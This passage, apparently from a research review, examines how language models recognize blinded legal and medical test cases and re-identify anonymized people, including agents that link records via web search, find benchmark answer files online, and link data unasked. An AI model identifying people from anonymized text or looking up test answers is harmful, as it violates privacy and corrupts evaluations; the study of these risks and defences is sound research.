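Only HIER-BERT lost more than a point, and Chalkidis and colleagues interpreted its drop as a sign of bias. The model may have learned, for example, that complaints about a particular police station tended to succeed. It could learn this from the training cases without any memory of the test cases. The small differences are therefore weak evidence about a current model, which may have read the test judgments and their outcomes. Chalkidis and colleagues did not test whether anyone could still identify the anonymized cases.

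Masking also does not remove another source of hindsight. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the facts in such a benchmark are the court's summary, written after it had heard both sides. The summary may already lean toward the outcome.

Raina and colleagues used recent cases instead of masking. In early experiments they noticed that models had memorized cases, especially much-discussed ones, so they collected freedom-of-expression judgments published from April 2025 onward. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted 77% to 82% of 22 outcomes correctly, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, one case fewer than the best prompt. About half of the judgments could still fall within the model's training period, so the test does not fully rule out memorization, but there is no sign that it helped much.

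In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, changed the names, and had OpenAI's o1 summarize the facts and each side's best arguments. The summaries kept the names of states, countries and government agencies. GPT-4o picked the winner 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%.

The researchers give a margin of error of about one point, but they asked each question 20 times and counted the answers as if they were independent. With 500 different cases, the margin is closer to four points, so all three models may have been guessing. GPT-4o could have reached its score by answering about 8% of cases correctly from memory and scoring 50% on the rest. The models had almost certainly seen the original opinions, so the summaries seem to have kept them from using much of what they remembered.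 Without a version of the summaries that kept the original names, it is impossible to know how much of this protection came from changing them.

Other benchmarks mask less. *DLawBench* (2026) omits the parties' personal names from its American cases but keeps statutory citations and dates.

### How well models know the case law

Evaluators can also give a model the identity of a case and ask what the court decided, which shows how much a mask has to hide. This test draws on the 5,314 multiple-choice questions in the test portion of the CaseHOLD dataset. Each question contains a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes that earlier case's holding, the legal rule the court applied.

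In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten models 406 of these questions with only the citation left in the passage. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time and the older GPT-4o-mini 34.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing. If the models guessed at random when they did not know a case, Gemini knew about 68% of the holdings and GPT-4o-mini about 18%. Clues in the citation, such as the court and the year, may explain some of the difference from chance.

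Hiding the citation had much less effect. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) replaced the case names and citations in the full passages with invented ones. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. When Demir repeated the test with newer models, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Gemini's fell from 88.7% to 85.5%.

Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but do not depend on it. This is the most natural reading, because the passage usually discusses the legal point and a good reader can work out which holding fits. But a model might also recognize the opinion from its legal discussion, which the invented names do not change. Demir acknowledges that the tests cannot rule out that the models saw these passages in training.

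### Recognizing a case without naming a party

The following blinded question, written for illustration, contains no party, judge, place or date:

> Couples from four states argue that the Fourteenth Amendment requires states to license marriages between two people of the same sex. Trial courts ruled for the couples, but an appeals court reversed. Will the Supreme Court rule for the couples?

The case is *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which the couples won 5–4 in 2015. The subject alone leaves few candidates, and the other details rule out the two best-known alternatives. *United States v. Windsor* concerned a federal law and rested on the Fifth Amendment. *Hollingsworth v. Perry* came from a single state, and the appeals court had ruled for the couples.

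A model may need only a case's subject to identify it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a trick question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's "same-sex marriage decision". The correct answer is that she joined the majority and that Roberts, Scalia, Thomas and Alito dissented. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the case from its subject and recall how individual justices voted.

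Heavier masking would remove facts needed to answer the question. An evaluator could write that members of Group_1 want Status_1, but a lawyer cannot apply the Fourteenth Amendment without knowing which group and which right are involved. Evaluators cannot disguise a famous case the way they can rescale a balance sheet, because the issue that identifies the case is also the issue the model must analyze.

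Less famous cases can leak in a similar way. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) includes a masked European judgment rewritten by a language model. The rewritten text still shows the country, the city of the applicant's lawyer and a complaint about a special prison regime for "dangerous" detainees. Several prisoners may have made that complaint, so these details may not identify the applicant. But if the court usually decided such complaints the same way, a model that has memorized those decisions can predict the outcome without identifying the prisoner. This is ordinary legal reasoning unless the model uses decisions made after this one, which would be look-ahead bias.

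An identification test that asks only for a party's name would miss cases that a model has memorized without the names. The Swiss example ruling still shows its file number and date, so a model could in principle have memorized every Swiss ruling and its outcome without being able to name a party. Evaluators should ask for the case, the year and the result instead, and accept a description such as "the same-sex marriage case" as recognition. They can also show the model only the statute and the procedural history and compare its predictions with those of a simple statistical model given the same information. If the language model does much better than the statistical model on cases from before its knowledge cutoff but not on later ones, that would suggest it has memorized the earlier cases.

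Newly written cases avoid the problem because no court has decided them. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) uses such cases for American tax law, where the statute determines the right answer. Newly written cases cannot test predictions of how judges will rule, because they have no real rulings to compare with the predictions.

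## Medical records and published cases

Evaluators take many medical reasoning cases from hospital notes and published case reports. Hospital notes have usually never been public, so a general-purpose model has had no chance to memorize them. Recognizing a patient is mainly a privacy problem, and someone would need to compare the note with a separate database to name the patient. Published case reports don't name the patient, but a model may have learned the whole case in training, including the diagnosis. Recognizing the case can then give the model the answer to the test question.

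### Matching hospital notes to patients

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could match masked notes about people with heart failure to the right patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Each patient had a profile with details such as sex, date of birth, address and medical record number.

The system uses two neural networks. One converts a masked note into a list of numbers, and the other converts a profile into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score for how well they match:

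score = f(profile) · g(note)

The researchers trained the networks to give the correct profile the highest score. They then gave the system masked notes from other patients and counted how often the top-scoring profile was correct.

The researchers compared three masking tools. Philter applies rules and word lists, BiLSTM-CRF is a neural network built for Dutch medical records, and ClinicalBERT is a small language model trained on clinical text. ClinicalBERT hid patients best. The system matched about 90% of unmasked notes to the right patient, and about 40% after ClinicalBERT had masked 5% of the text. When ClinicalBERT masked everything it flagged, which was more than 20% of the text, the system still matched 9%, whereas a random guess among several thousand patients would almost never be right.

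Morris and colleagues attribute about half of the successful re-identifications of heavily masked notes to indirect identifiers. In one case, only one patient in the database had a particular combination of age, sex and city of origin.

The 9% rate comes from notes chosen to contain as many of the profile details as possible, so it is not typical of hospital notes. The researchers switched to these notes after an early version, which used the first note on file for each patient, matched only 5%. A larger model might do better, since these networks had only 125 million and 111 million parameters and sometimes chose the wrong patient even when the record number was still visible.

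The experiment measures how much identifying detail remained after masking, not what a model remembers from pretraining. The networks learned to match notes with profiles from the hospital's own records, and the system could not name anyone without the list of candidates that the researchers supplied. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often a general model would recognize a patient in a blinded medical test.

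A less direct method produced a much lower rate. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, trained a small language model on notes from NYU Langone, another New York hospital system. The model predicted the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighborhood income, and the year and month of the note, from a masked note. The researchers then picked a random patient in the database who fit the predictions. At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always predicting the most common values. These six facts allow only 5,760 combinations, so even perfect predictions could not have singled out most of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test.

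For an evaluator, the predictions matter more than the matches. The model predicted even the month of a note better than chance. A general model that could date a note to the spring of 2020 might favor a COVID-19 diagnosis without any information about the patient. Masking also removed little of the evidence about where patients lived. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 78 at predicting the borough from masked notes and 83 from the originals. It scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, which no medical evaluation can leave out of its source data.

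Some hospital notes may have reached training data. MIMIC, a large collection of masked records from a Boston hospital, is available to approved researchers, and many papers and datasets draw on it. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a diagnosis test from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC and checks whether models have memorized MIMIC text verbatim. The main scores give little sign of memorized diagnoses, since models without extra training found only 3% to 31% of the well-supported diagnoses that the record did not state outright. Models can also learn private notes when a hospital fine-tunes them on its records, and *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a test for memorization in Llama models fine-tuned this way.

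### Identifiers missing from the reference labels

Developers usually score a masking tool on notes in which annotators have marked the identifiers. If the annotators missed some, the score is too high. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI…*, using 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight language models tested, removed 96% of these identifiers, while two specialized tools removed 76% and 80%.

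In one run, Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, of which 61 were local names such as the hospital's abbreviation, TCH, or the name of a building. Listing these kinds of identifiers in the prompt reduced the 61 to 13. The researchers wrote the list after studying errors on the same notes, so the improvement might be smaller on other notes.

The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. The scoring counted these as mistakes, but an expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were real identifiers. The researchers then re-marked the 10 notes with the largest disagreements, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those notes, the share of identifiers removed with the standard prompt fell from 97% to 85%.

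The drop would probably be smaller on typical notes. But the expert reviewed only items that a model had flagged, so identifiers that both the annotators and the models missed were not counted.

Indirect identifiers, such as a building's name, can expose a patient. Palacios and colleagues cite an earlier study of Washington State hospital records that contained no names or addresses. News reports were still enough to single out the records of 35 out of 81 people.

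Masking more text can make an evaluation less valid. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several de-identification tools on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. ClinicalBERT removed 93% of the identifying text but also 19% of the rest. Meta's Llama 3.3 removed 99% of the identifying text and less than 2% of the rest. Some of the additional text they removed was probably names of doctors and clinics, which the labels did not count as identifiers. Some may have been drug names or test results, and a model that misdiagnoses a patient from such a letter may do so because that evidence is missing.

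### What identifies a published case

Case reports make convenient test questions because they are detailed and usually end with a confirmed diagnosis. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws its cases from 260 journals. Other benchmarks use the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that began in 1923 and in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case.

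Removing names does not anonymize these cases, because the clinical description identifies them. One title in the series is "A 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever, and hypoxemia", and test questions often open with the same kinds of details. For *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected 7,102 cases from the series. Identifying one of them takes 12.8 bits of information. If the patients' ages were spread evenly over 64 values, age and sex would supply 7 bits, and the symptoms would need to supply fewer than 6.

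A doctor needs most of these details to make a diagnosis. For example, one case in the series concerns a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure. The country helps to identify the article, but it also helps with the diagnosis because some infections occur mainly in certain regions. Famous court cases pose the same problem.

### Checking for memorized wording

Evaluators have instead looked for signs that models memorized the test material. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored about 87% on two sets of practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. It also checks for memorization with a completion test called MELD, which prompts the model to reproduce a question and measures how closely the output matches the original wording.

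GPT-4 did not reproduce any of the licensing questions with even 50% overlap. The positive control was SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension test, whose questions GPT-4 reproduced with 99% overlap 17% of the time. The licensing questions were behind a paywall, so GPT-4 was less likely to have trained on them.

Nori and colleagues describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match is strong evidence of memorization, but a model may also have memorized text that MELD doesn't flag. SQuAD is also an easy control, since many copies are probably online, whereas a model may have seen a given medical case only once or twice. More importantly, a model could remember the diagnosis in a case without the wording, just as models recognized people from paraphrased Wikipedia biographies.

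*From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar check on a benchmark built from biomedical articles. Two models reproduced the wording of about 1% or less of the questions. However, a model can have learned an article's content without reproducing the wording of a question about it.

GPT-4 also answered licensing questions that referred to an image it could not see, getting 70% of them right in one set and 80% in the other. Nori and colleagues attribute this to logical reasoning and test-taking strategies, and in the example they print, the text alone is enough to choose the answer. But memorized answers could have produced the same scores.

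### Comparing older and newer cases

A model should not be able to recall cases published after its training. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises. The model being tested starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. A second model has the full case and reveals only what the first one requests.

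OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which has a model play a panel of five doctors, scored highest at 85.5%. Twenty-one human doctors, working without search engines or colleagues, averaged 19.9% on the newest 56 cases.

To check for memorization, the researchers held back those 56 cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. It did about as well on them as on the other 248, and the researchers conclude that memorization did not drive its gains.

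The comparison is good evidence that the models did not rely mainly on recall, but it could have missed a smaller effect. The researchers state that most, not all, of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended. With so few cases, the margin of error around a score of 80% is about ten percentage points. The newer cases may also have been easier, because AI systems tended to score higher on them, and this could have offset a drop in scores from the models not having memorized them. The doctors' scores cannot show whether the newer cases were easier, because the doctors did not diagnose any of the older ones. Having them diagnose a sample of those would have been a useful control.

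By the worst-case formula, if o3 would otherwise have scored no better than the doctors, it would have had to recognize 73% of the 304 cases and recall every diagnosis to reach 78.6%. The similar results on older and newer cases make that very unlikely. A recognition rate of 30% is harder to rule out, and would put o3's accuracy on the remaining cases at about 69%. The tests o3 ordered cost an average of $7,850 per case, which counts slightly against recall, because a model that recalled the diagnosis would not need so many tests.

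Buckley and colleagues made a similar comparison on CPC-Bench, their benchmark built from the journal's cases, and report that models performed about as well on newer cases. As another check, they gave their diagnostic system, CaBot, 72 referral letters about patients with undiagnosed diseases. A model is unlikely to have seen such letters in training.

CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, named the specific diagnosis or gene for 64% of the patients. For most of them, the reference answer was a suggested diagnosis that doctors had not confirmed. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 letters that did not, CaBot succeeded with 31%. Using private cases can prevent a model from recalling a published answer, but evaluators still need to check that the text does not contain the answer.

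### Changing the details of a case

A model that has memorized a case may keep giving the original diagnosis after an evaluator changes the evidence. *MedEinst* (2026) contains pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, both versions have the same long description of symptoms, but the patient's history lists a collapsed lung in the first and a deep-vein blood clot in the second.

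A model may miss the change because it favors the diagnosis that the symptoms most often suggest, without having memorized anything. *MedEinst* mainly tests for this bias, since it adapts its cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients, rather than from published reports.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model receives a different answer as a target and has to find the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. For a question about the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, changing the patient's weight to 100 kg was enough. Success suggests that the model understands what the answer depends on, but the test would not detect whether the model had also memorized the original question.

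Rewriting a case can also change how hard it is. *MemoReason* (2026), which is not about medicine, points out that rewritten passages may put the evidence in a different place or require different reasoning. A lower score might then have nothing to do with memory. It instead fills the same templates with either real or fictitious details, so the structure and the logic of the question stay fixed. This would be difficult with medical cases, because invented symptoms and test results still have to fit a real disease.

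Evaluators can test recall alone by removing the case from the input. *TRAP* (2026) describes models trained on published cases, each labeled with an invented patient identifier. The test then gives only the identifier and asks for the diagnosis, so the model has to remember which diagnosis went with it. An evaluator could adapt this to existing models by giving only a journal's volume and page number, much as Demir gave models only the citation of a court case. A correct diagnosis would show that the model knows the article, but not whether it recognizes the same case from a blinded description.

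### The missing identification test

No published study appears to have given models blinded case reports and asked them to name the source articles. Researchers have checked for memorized wording, tested models on newer cases and altered case details, but these methods do not directly measure whether models can identify the source. Nobody therefore knows how often current models recognize the published cases in diagnostic benchmarks.

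Related tests suggest that the rate could be substantial. Fezzi's four models recognized many masked cancer trials. In a CPC-Bench task that resembles source recognition, Buckley and colleagues removed a citation from a passage in one of the journal's cases and asked models to name the missing article. With ten guesses and no search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 44% of the time and o3 27%. These models can evidently recall specific medical articles from context. But finding the source of a medical claim is a different task from recognizing a patient's case, and doctors probably cite well-known articles more often than obscure ones.

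A direct test would have to account for the possibility that a model diagnoses a rare disease first and then recalls an article about a similar patient. Naming the article would not show that recalling it had helped the model reach the diagnosis. To reduce this problem, evaluators could show only the opening sentences of a case before asking for its source. They could also ask for details that can't be inferred from the diagnosis, such as the year of publication or the expert who discussed the case. Cases published after the model's knowledge cutoff would show how often it guesses such details correctly.

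## Identification from indirect details, with and without web search

A model can identify the person in an anonymized text in two ways. It may remember someone who fits the details, or it may compare the details with outside records, which today usually means searching the web. Some benchmarks give models search tools, so both ways can matter to an evaluator. A few recent experiments measure both on the same texts.

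### Linking records before language models

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, postcode, sex and date of birth. Hospital data that many American states collected and shared often contained the last three without the name, so anyone could match the two files. Coincidental matches would be rare because five postcodes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters.

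Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that these three details single out 87% of Americans. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the analysis with the 2000 census and got 63%, so Sweeney's figure may be too high. Coarser details single out far fewer people; Sweeney's estimate fell to 18% when she used the county instead of the postcode.

Details other than demographics can identify a person. Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's record, even if the rating dates were two weeks off and some of the ratings were wrong. They used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users.

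The method works because most people have rated a few obscure films, and almost nobody else has rated the same few. But hundreds of subscribers share almost any single rating, so no column seems identifying by itself, and a publisher cannot list the indirect identifiers in advance and delete them. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they anonymize long texts such as earnings calls.

### Agents that do the matching

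*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix test with AI agents. The researchers gave each agent a few of one user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records the ratings came from. The agents could run code but could not search the web. The older method appears as a range because the researchers ran it with two settings.

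| Ratings supplied | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Ko and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 scored 79.2% and the older method 56.0%. But that version of the older method tolerated dates up to 14 days off, although the researchers had shifted them by up to 21 days. The version with a 21-day tolerance scored 60.2%, which is the fairer baseline. GPT-5 still beat it by 19 percentage points, but Claude 4.5 did not, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more ratings, the older method did nearly as well as the agents. The agents mainly reduce the effort required, since a few sentences of instructions replace a purpose-built algorithm.

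In the Netflix test, the model was given both sets of records, so it did not need to remember anybody. Interviews are harder to re-identify because the agent has to find the second set itself. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to select the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and another to search the web for the publications. Li confirmed matches for six of the 24. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

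The scientists had described a recent project from first idea to final output, and few papers combine the same niche problem with the same unusual method. Finding a thesis identifies the interviewee because it has only one author, while finding a paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to its authors.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify 33 of the same scientists. They judged nine of its identifications correct and two wrong, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. Both studies relied on manual checks because nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key.

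Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, account handles and personal links, and asked the agent who the person was. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. The rate would probably be lower for users who are trying to hide their identities, which people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not.

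In a second experiment, without web search, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system summarized each profile, used text similarity to pick the 100 closest accounts, and had reasoning models choose one and rate their confidence. With the confidence cutoff set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the right accounts, compared with 4.4% for similarity alone and 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

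A larger pool offered little extra protection. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the full pool. The amount of shared detail mattered more. In another experiment, which linked pairs of Reddit profiles through the films they discussed, the success rate was 3% when the two profiles had one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts. They argue that memorization alone cannot explain the results, because more reasoning improved them. This is weak evidence, because more reasoning helped at 99% precision but not at 90% in the LinkedIn experiment, and longer reasoning could also help a model retrieve memorized information.

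Writing style can also identify an author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that models can name an author from a single text, even in private collections whose authorship was never public. For peer reviews that detection software flagged as AI-written, the models named the reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time. Paraphrasing a chief executive's statement with a language model may therefore hide the style, but it leaves most of the content in place.

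### Linking that nobody asked for

Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents link records when the user has not asked them to identify anyone. Their benchmark, InferLink, uses pairs of invented tables with ten records each. Exactly one person appears in both tables, and the tables share five kinds of detail, two of them distinctive. The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request.

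| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a specified person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

In one ordinary request, the user asked whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the right records in 77% of such cases. But Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, and it is hard to relate reviews to spending without matching the customers. Linking was a natural step in the work, so the result is little evidence of what a model would do with one blinded document and nothing to compare it with. An agent given Tarrowby's blinded accounts and a database of named companies would be in much the same position as Claude.

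GPT-5 linked records in 13% of cases during ordinary analysis and in 85% when asked to. An identification test therefore measures what a model can do when told to identify someone, which may be much more than it does during another task.

An instruction not to link records reduced Claude's re-identification rate on ordinary requests from 77% to 7%, with little loss of quality. When the user asked for a specific person, the same instruction reduced Claude's task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45, because Claude also stopped doing legitimate parts of the work.

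### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to test identification on people whose identities were already known. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, said who they were and linked to web pages about themselves. A small OpenAI model used details from those pages to write an invented interview with each person about AI at work. The interviews followed the pattern of Anthropic's and described employers and publications without naming them. Two other models then flagged transcripts for reviewers, who checked them and removed all personal names and other direct identifiers, such as the titles of an author's own books.

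About half of the collected details survived in the interviews in some form. When 30 people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li told fifteen configurations, each a model with particular settings, to identify the interviewee. Configurations with web access could make up to ten searches, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA. The five strongest configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees.

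The study also tested four models without search. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the people, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. The no-search results are the most relevant to ordinary blinded evaluations, but the study does not include them for the Gemini models or GPT-5.6 Terra.

Identification also depended on occupation. Averaged across the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's field, institution and publications together point to one person, whereas many actors share the same film credits. The interviews may also have contributed, since the actors' transcripts contained 25% of the details collected about them, compared with 44% for the journalists.

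Stated confidence was useful for only some of the models. Without search, Kimi K3 marked fewer guesses as high-confidence, but more than 93% of those were still correct. DeepSeek's "very high" confidence guesses were right 99% of the time with search but only 55% without it. An evaluator who wants to use confidence to find items a model has recognized would have to check how reliable it is for each model, and again whenever the tools change.

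These rates do not apply to people in general. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, so they may have missed some. But most of the gap probably comes from the difference in subjects. Everyone in AgentDoxx has public web pages, from which the interviews were written. The r/IAmA discussions may also be in the models' training data, which blocking search results does not affect.

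### Separating recall from discovery

A model with search may find a person's name on a web page, or it may guess the name first and then search to confirm it. Wen and Li distinguish the two cases by checking the search log to see whether the correct name appears first in a search result or in one of the model's queries.

Wen and Li call an identification corroboration if the model searches for the name before any result has shown it, because the name must then have come from the model. They call it discovery if the model searches for the name only after it has appeared in a result. Some correct identifications fit neither category because the model never searched for the name.

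| Configuration with search | Corroboration | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.4% of interviews | 19.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20.9% | 20.8% |

For the other three of the five strongest configurations (two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra with maximum reasoning), discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. All five had nearly the same overall success rate, which is therefore a poor measure of how much a model remembers.

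Wen and Li checked the distinction by testing the models without web search. Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people in the corroboration group but only 25% of those in the discovery group, and GLM identified 80% and 18%. The grouping is therefore a good but imperfect guide to whether a model can identify someone from memory. The models could have named some of the "discovered" people without searching, so counting only the corroboration group understates recall.

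Finding the right page was the hardest part of a search. Even the best configuration retrieved the correct name for only 53% of the interviews, but when the name appeared anywhere in the results, the configurations identified the person 91% of the time. When a configuration retrieved the right name but failed to identify the person, it usually named someone else. In an evaluation, such a mistake could also distort the answer, because a model might forecast Tarrowby's earnings from what happened to another toolmaker.

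### Removing names, planting false details and forbidding identification

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 of the transcripts with twelve of the configurations. The table gives the average identification rate, along with the rates for Kimi K3, one of the strongest attackers, and GPT-4.1 Mini, the only model without search in this part of the study.

| Defence | Average of twelve | Kimi K3 with search | GPT-4.1 Mini without search |
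|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% |
| Software removes remaining named entities | 62.0% | 85.3% | 5.6% |
| The same, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.0% | 4.9% |
| A trained model redacts identifying passages | 35.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| The same passages paraphrased instead | 48.4% | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 5.6% |
| Instruction not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 7.0% | 6.3% |

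The starting rate of 75.1% is high because Wen and Li sampled only transcripts in which at least one configuration had already identified the person. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so a second attempt on the unchanged text might have scored lower, and the drop from 75.1% to 62.0% may overstate the effect of removing names. After the removal, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. The software changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases about a role, a project and a period of time.

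Replacing true details with false ones worked better and required a similarly small edit. When a language model substituted plausible alternatives of the same kind, changing 0.85% of the characters, every attacker failed on 44 of the 143 transcripts. Several reasoning models noticed contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. An evaluator who plants false details also risks changing the correct answer, as a false debt figure in Tarrowby's filing would, though a false city is probably harmless.

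Telling the models not to identify anyone produced the lowest average identification rate, but it changed their answers more than their searches. The rate fell by about 70%, while the share of cases in which the correct name appeared in the search results fell by about 40%, from 76.6% to 43.8%. Among the answers that named nobody, 37% came after the correct name had appeared in the results, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro named no one correctly, but its searches returned the right name for 62% of the transcripts. Llama 4 Maverick mostly did not follow the instruction and identified slightly more people than without it.

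Adding "do not try to identify the company" to a prompt may make the model name the company less often without stopping the company's identity from influencing its answers. The instruction also makes the model's written answers an unreliable way to check whether the anonymization worked.

None of these figures show how well masking works against a model with good memory and no search. GPT-4.1 Mini identified eight people instead of 16 when the software removed named entities, but it could identify few people even before that. Wen and Li did not test the defences on Kimi K3, GLM or DeepSeek without search, which would be the most informative test for evaluators.

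### Deciding what to mask

Masking works best when its designers know which details to look for. Krčo and colleagues tested twelve anonymization tools on the synthetic texts in RAT-Bench, using GPT-4.1 as an attacker that inferred personal details without searching the web. Averaged over the tools, the attacker could still re-identify 44% of the people after anonymization when the text stated the details plainly, and 69% when the details had unusual formats or spellings. When the text only implied the details, the attacker could re-identify 28%, compared with 32% without anonymization.

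The researchers also tested a method that resembles entity neutering but targets personal details instead of company names. On texts with plainly stated details, it reduced re-identification to 2% when they specified the exact kinds of detail the attacker would look for. The rate was 56% when they used the standard list from Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. Masked text that passes the method's own check may still be re-identified by a model that uses a kind of detail the check omits.

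*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, an anonymization system that uses a web-connected model to find which details in a given text could identify someone. It then masks those passages, writes several possible replacements and keeps the version that reveals least.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Depending on the attacker, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the interviewees after Presidio had removed names, 10 to 12 after an earlier iterative rewriter had edited the text, and zero to seven after AURA had edited it using its tailored lists. Even zero out of 53 is compatible with a true re-identification rate of about 5%.

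AURA's texts preserved 72% to 76% of the content the researchers wanted to keep, compared with 96% for Presidio. A method based on differential privacy, which adds mathematically controlled noise, prevented every identification at its strictest setting but left none of that content recoverable.

### What web access changes in a benchmark

A model under evaluation would probably recognize fewer items than these experiments report, because it has another task to do and many of the subjects it reads about are more obscure than the people in AgentDoxx. Companies listed on a stock exchange are less obscure, however, because they publish a lot about themselves.

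Search increases the risk in three ways. First, it raises the identification rate, as it did for all four models that Wen and Li tested with and without it. In Chen and colleagues' test on founder profiles, the attacker with search also did far better than the one without, although the two attackers were different models.

Search also removes the need to remember the outcome. In the made-up example at the start, memory raised a model's score from 55% to 59.5%. Suppose search increases the share of companies it recognizes from 40% to 50%, and the share of those whose outcome it knows from 50% to 90%. If it still uses half of the outcomes it knows, it answers 22.5% of all cases from known outcomes and scores about 65%. A knowledge cutoff no longer protects the test, because the model can look up anything published before the day of the test.

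Finally, an agent may find the benchmark itself. When Wen and Li first searched for the people in Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, 124 transcripts produced a confident result. In 60 of those, the agent had found Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person. If a benchmark's answers are online, an agent can look them up without identifying the company or knowing anything about it.

Evaluators can use search logs to detect re-identification during the real task, without asking the model for a name. If a model working on a blinded forecast searches for "Tarrowby Tools" before any result has mentioned the company, it has recognized the company from the text. The absence of the name from the log is much weaker evidence that the model didn't recognize the company, since it may have done so without searching for it.

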